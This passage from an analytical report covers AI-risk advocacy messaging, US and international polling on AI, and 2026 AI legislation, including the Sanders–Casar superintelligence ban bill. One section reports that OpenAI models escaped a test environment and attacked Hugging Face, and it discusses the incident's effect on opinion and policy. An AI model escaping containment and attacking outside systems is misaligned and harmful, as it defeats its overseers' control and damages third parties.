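A PauseAI organizer tried the first approach and gave it up after about a year of reflection. The organizer had expected people who joined for other reasons to come to fear extinction, just as people who stop eating meat for the climate often come to care about animals. PauseAI got the organizers of Artists Against Generative AI, an 80,000-member Facebook group, to share its material, but nobody responded. Media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The organizer now thinks that PauseAI should put extinction first in everything it does, and that even successful campaigns on other subjects would have taken the group in the wrong direction.

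This experience shows only that PauseAI recruited few people through copyright, not that those who joined for that reason refused to change their minds. Artists may want payment for their work more than they want a pause. PauseAI also did not test a message about extinction on a similar group, and that message might have failed too.

Nate Soares makes a different argument in *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thinks listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment about extinction and are more likely to take the risk seriously if advocates state it plainly, as a sensible concern. An advocate who fears extinction but talks only about jobs also risks losing people's trust when they discover the advocate's real concern.

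Soares is talking about the speaker's manner, while the message tests compared short written texts, so they do not refute his view. ControlAI's success with British parliamentarians fits it, since its staff described the danger without softening it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* accepts that this worked in Parliament but argues that the wider public needs a different approach. A legislator in a private meeting can ask questions for half an hour, while someone scrolling on a phone may read one sentence.

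Advocates can sometimes combine a complaint about the present with a warning about extinction. PauseAI held a protest because it believed Google DeepMind had broken promises made at an international summit in Seoul. A broken promise is easy to understand, and the group's signs, speeches and comic sketch all explained that this one mattered because of the risk of extinction. None of the message tests above measured this combination.

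### Evidence that would decide between them

The dispute depends on how many people each opening message recruits and how many of those recruits later support a halt. Suppose that for every 1,000 people who see a message about jobs, 40 join a mailing list, while a message about extinction brings in only 10. If 90% of the extinction recruits support a halt a year later, that is nine people, so the jobs message does better only if more than nine of its 40 recruits, or about 23%, also support one. Experiments give some idea of how many people each message recruits, but advocates on both sides are guessing how many of them will later support a halt.

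A large campaign such as Team Human could measure this by randomly showing visitors to its website an opening about children, one about extinction, or one that moved from the first to the second. It should also show some of them the industry's best reply. A year later, it could ask all the visitors it could still reach, including those who were no longer active, whether they supported an international halt and had contacted a representative about it. If one opening turned 10 in every 1,000 visitors into lasting supporters and another turned only five, the campaign would need answers from about 4,700 visitors per opening for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more people than took part in the whole Social Change Lab trial, but very few for a campaign whose creators have hundreds of millions of subscribers.

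## Have opinion and law changed, and what changed them?

By the fall of 2026, large majorities of Americans wanted AI to develop more slowly and wanted the government to set rules for it, but Congress had passed no law that would do either. This is partly because people can agree with a statement in a poll without caring much about it.

### Slower, but not stopped

In late September, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults. They found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

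That month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered respondents four answers to what American AI companies should do. It found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Even the 30% chose a temporary stop, which is much milder than a permanent ban on superintelligence.

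More people support rules for AI than support any particular pace of development. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that chose their participants at random. All five found more people negative than positive about AI, but by very different margins. When Pew Research Center let people say they were equally concerned and excited, 37% did so, while 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited. In an Ipsos poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, which left almost nobody in the middle, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). Pessimists outnumber optimists by almost six to one on Pew's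 question and by about four to three on Ipsos's.

### How many people fear extinction?

The share of Americans who fear extinction from AI ranges from about a quarter to about three-quarters, depending on the question. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov asks more bluntly how concerned people are that AI might bring about "the end of the human race". According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned in September 2026. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that only 27% of registered voters said extinction was likely when asked a few months earlier.

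These answers are compatible, since someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction can be very concerned about it and still call it unlikely. But the differences between them make it easy to invent a trend. In 2023, 43% of Americans were concerned about the end of the human race (YouGov, 2023), and comparing that with Quinnipiac's 73% would suggest that fear had risen by 30 points. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reports that 76% of voters in another 2023 poll thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Comparing that figure with Quinnipiac's would suggest that fear had fallen by 3 points.

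### What has changed since 2023

Surveys that repeat the same question are a better guide to how opinion has changed. Pew Research Center has asked Americans every year since 2021 how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. Its *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that 38% were more concerned than excited in 2022, 52% in 2023 and 52% again in June 2026. Almost all of the rise came within a year of ChatGPT's release.

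Other poll questions show a second rise in concern, beginning in 2025. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that in a survey by Gallup and Bentley University, the share who said AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. Pew's question may have missed this change because people who were already concerned couldn't give a more concerned answer.

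More people also seem to think AI is advancing too fast, though no single pollster covers the whole period. In 2023, 49% thought so, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. In February 2026, 63% said so in response to a similar question, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

The largest change is the gap that has opened between liberals and conservatives. In 2023, they were about equally worried about AI ending humanity, at 42% and 45%. Since then, the liberal figure has risen by 19 points, while the conservative figure has not changed. Opinion on the pace of AI may also be dividing by party. Around June 1, 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to YouGov (2026). In the Associated Press poll of late September, the figures were 76% and 54%. Some of the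 wider gap may come from differences in the two pollsters' methods.

Early advocates avoided public campaigns partly because they feared dividing people by party. Opinion does now differ by party, but not by enough to rule out a bipartisan law. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that in February and March 2026, 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

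### Opinion in other countries

Americans are among the more pessimistic people in the world about AI. In a 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 35% of Americans said AI was having a negative effect on society and 10% a positive one, while most thought the effect was mixed. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) reports that Americans were also more pessimistic than people in most of the other countries about jobs and online disinformation. In the same survey, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

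Australians have also become more worried. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 64% think AI's risks outweigh its benefits, up from 52% in 2024. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a 2026 Gallup finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear the future more. Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West".

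This pattern complicates a global halt because voter pressure is growing mainly in rich democracies, while an agreement would also need the support of governments whose citizens expect more good than harm from AI.

### Believing without voting

Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between May 29 and June 3, 2026, measured both voters' beliefs about AI and its salience, or how much the issue influences how they vote or act. Only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of those polled thought AI would probably make humanity extinct but did not put it in their top two.

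Going by these figures, people who expected extinction were also hardly more likely than others to make AI a priority. Only about 2% of all voters both expected extinction and ranked AI near the top, which is roughly 7% of those who expected it. Another 4% ranked AI near the top without expecting extinction, which is between 5% and 6% of the other 73% of voters. Rounding could account for the small difference. This suggests that persuading another million voters that extinction was likely would change very few votes. Coleman and colleagues found the same indifference in their experiments.

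Everyday concerns may bring AI into politics more easily. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% said higher electricity bills were their biggest concern, 24% chose blackouts and 21% chose lost jobs. In the October Ipsos poll, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centers. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centers had become a prominent issue in major races before the November 2026 midterm elections.

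Voters who wanted slower AI had no obvious party to choose in those elections. Labow reports that 23% trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. A candidate could also oppose a local data center without taking a position on superintelligence, so a vote for that candidate is weak evidence of support for a halt.

An issue that only 6% of voters rank near the top can still decide a close race. If 70% of those voters preferred the candidate with stricter AI policies and 30% the other, the stricter candidate would gain 2.4 percentage points. But that assumes they would vote on AI alone, and most of them have another top issue.

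### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The damage was minimal, but the event resembled scenarios that safety researchers had warned about for years and critics had called science fiction.

The story kept growing until September, with the AI workers' letter, METR's finding that the case was worse than people had understood, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's first essay on pacing. By the time pollsters surveyed the public again, people had heard about the incident, the warnings and the political argument over both.

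The clearest comparison shows no effect. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September. Each poll included about 1,400 people, so chance alone could produce a difference of almost four points. But the question was about daily life, and someone can be alarmed by what happened at OpenAI and still find a chatbot useful at work. When asked directly in September which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

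The February and September figures on the pace of AI, 63% and 64%, are hard to compare because 16% of people in Pew's February poll said they were not sure, while almost everyone in the September poll chose an answer. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that Pew's later survey of 5,273 adults, from October 12 to 18, found more Americans worried that AI was moving too fast than before. Worries about its effects on schools and the environment also rose sharply, driven mostly by young adults, and an attack on Hugging Face seems unlikely to have caused that.

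The share of Americans who called AI bad for humanity rose from 47% to 52% between August and December in Reuters/Ipsos polls, according to Lenta.ru's *Больше половины американцев назвали ИИ вредным для человечества* (2026), a Russian news report. The report links the rise to the failures of transport and banking systems in November. But the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up* (2026) reported that the companies and the government had found no evidence that a cyberattack caused those failures. If the outages did change opinion, people were reacting to a danger they already expected, whether or not AI was responsible.

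### When incidents change policy

The political scientist Thomas Birkland has studied why some disasters lead to new laws and others don't. In *After Disaster* (1997) he describes "potential focusing events", which are sudden and rare, and either cause harm or suggest greater harm to come. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of it at about the same time. He compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their effect depends heavily on who has organized beforehand.

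Hurricanes destroy whole towns, but no strong movement was ready to demand new policies after them. When the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, environmental groups had pictures of dying animals, and Congress had oil spill bills it had failed to pass for more than a decade. The Oil Pollution Act became law about 17 months later. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had a different result because both sides had already organized. Opponents of nuclear power saw proof of the danger, while supporters pointed out that the reactor's containment had held. Regulators tightened their rules, but the political argument continued much as before.

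The incident at OpenAI was sudden and rare, and it suggested that worse could follow. But it injured nobody, so no victims could testify before Congress, and the public learned the facts over several weeks. The two sides had also organized, much as opposing sides did over nuclear power. By Birkland's account, such an event should bring more attention but a stalemate over legislation, which is roughly what had happened by the end of 2026. Only five months had passed by then, though, and the Oil Pollution Act took much longer to become law.

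A more harmful incident could have a much faster effect. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress put airport screening under federal control in about ten weeks. But laws passed in a hurry tend to focus on the disaster that prompted them. If a model escaped from a test environment, legislators might require more secure test environments but do nothing about how fast models improve.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

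On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the bill's supporters. One of them, the DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said the most likely outcome of the present course is an existential catastrophe.

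The pause would start immediately and cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. It would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose the right to exist.

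The bill's limit is ten times as high as the cap in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, and about half of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed. As described earlier, a fixed limit becomes less effective as training methods improve. If better methods keep cutting the necessary compute by two-thirds a year, a run just under the limit could after three years achieve what takes about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations today. The condition for ending the pause is also unreliable, because Congress could prolong the pause indefinitely by refusing to fund the department, and a president who wanted to end it early could declare the department fully staffed.

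The definition of superintelligence may cause more trouble. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It does not specify whether the comparison is with an average person or the best experts. If a court chose the average person, the ban might cover models that millions of people already use, and the department would have to supervise their destruction. The definition also includes AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is closer to what advocates fear, but testers have no agreed way to measure that ability.

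The pause would bind American companies immediately, whatever China did, and even Amodei rejects such a unilateral halt. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls. The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass a Congress with Republican majorities. The bill matters more as a sign of what politicians now consider worth proposing, three years after Yudkowsky called for an indefinite ban in an opinion article in *Time*.

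### What is law and what is not

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three other major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to others, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

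None of these proposals is law, and none would halt AI development in general. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to pacing it. If forecasts that AI could replace the best AI researchers in 2027 are right, an 18-month delay could mean the Act's limits take effect after the acceleration they were meant to control.

President Donald Trump's language changed faster than his policy. In mid-September he dismissed the fear that AI would destroy humanity (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Three weeks later he announced a task force under the director of national intelligence (*Washington Examiner*, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form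 of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

In September, 67% of Americans disapproved of how the president was handling AI, which gave him reason to adjust his tone, though the polls can't show whether that is why he did. Neither the White House Accord on Super Intelligence nor the planned hotline with China for reporting AI incidents is an act of Congress or gives an agency new legal power to stop a company from training a model.

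The European Union and California have binding rules. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Sanders and Casar chose the same threshold, but the Act lets developers continue work above it. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety plans, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered faster implementation of a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Maryland Governor Wes Moore announced his own plan.

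Governments have therefore passed laws that require testing, reporting and disclosure. No government mentioned here has enacted a halt, a cap on training or a limit on the pace of AI research.

### The campaign against restrictions

The best-funded opponents of strict rules work through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs backed by venture capitalists and AI executives. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Transformer reported in spring 2026 that the network had disclosed more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million. The Future of Life Institute's advertising campaign that year cost $8 million. Spending on this scale can matter a great deal when few voters care strongly about an issue, because a legislator who supports strict rules risks well-funded opposition and can expect to gain few votes.

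Their most serious argument is that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the United States may give up its lead without making anyone safer. Gan's model lends this some support, since a follower gains quickly on a leader that stops. Voters seem less convinced. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December 2025, eight in ten preferred careful development to manage risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. But respondents were not asked what they would accept if caution meant that China took the lead. Someone who favors care in general could still reject a unilateral pause if it clearly had that result.

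Opponents also say that alarm protects the leading companies. A company with hundreds of lawyers and safety testers could obtain a federal charter more easily than a new competitor. This is a fair criticism of permanent licensing but a weak one of the proposed pause, because a pause above 10²⁵ operations would stop the leading companies' most important work without restricting small developers.

The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed efforts to warn the public as "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money". Wealthy donors did finance much of the safety movement, and Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favor AI rules. It is fair to ask who pays for these warnings, and also who pays for the campaign against regulation, which includes a network financed by AI investors. The public doesn't much trust either side of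 the industry, and in the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### How much credit do advocates deserve?

Advocates' strongest case for having changed public opinion comes from 2023. In Britain, the share of people who named AI as a top threat to human survival rose by ten points that year, after six years of tracking. YouGov (2023) links the rise to both ChatGPT, which impressed people with what AI could do, and the Center for AI Safety's statement, which presented AI as an extinction risk. Because the two came within about six months of each other, polls can't separate their effects.

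Campaigns about extinction explain the second rise less well. Most of it came before the incident of July 2026, and the concerns that grew were about everyday life. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, links young adults' growing concern to jobs. In the Gallup survey, nearly eight in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. But YouGov found that the share of workers who feared for their own jobs or hours stayed at about 35% from 2023 to 2025. People seem to worry more about AI's future effects on the country than about how it has affected them so far.

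Use of AI also grew quickly while opinion soured. The share of Americans who used it daily in their personal lives rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Heavy users were less pessimistic than people who never used AI, though, so personal experience doesn't seem to explain the souring. In an Annenberg survey from early 2026, 34% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 46% of non-users (Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026)). Frequent users may still take the extreme risks more seriously. YouGov reports that in a 2023 poll, 63% of them were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used AI tools. Experience may convince people that AI is both useful and powerful, or people who already find AI important may use it more.

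Advocates have had a more visible influence on the content of proposed laws. Yudkowsky and Soares met Sanders seven months before he introduced a ban much like the one they wanted. In California, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety helped sponsor a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and that defeat led to a milder law in 2025. In both cases, advocates had a remedy ready before most voters asked for one, though the legislators might have acted without them.

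Birkland's work would predict this role for advocates. Frightening incidents, data centers and worries about jobs made politicians want to act on AI, and advocates had little control over any of these. But without the advocates' years of preparation, the bills of 2026 would probably have dealt much more with electricity prices and chatbots for children, and much less with who may train a frontier model.
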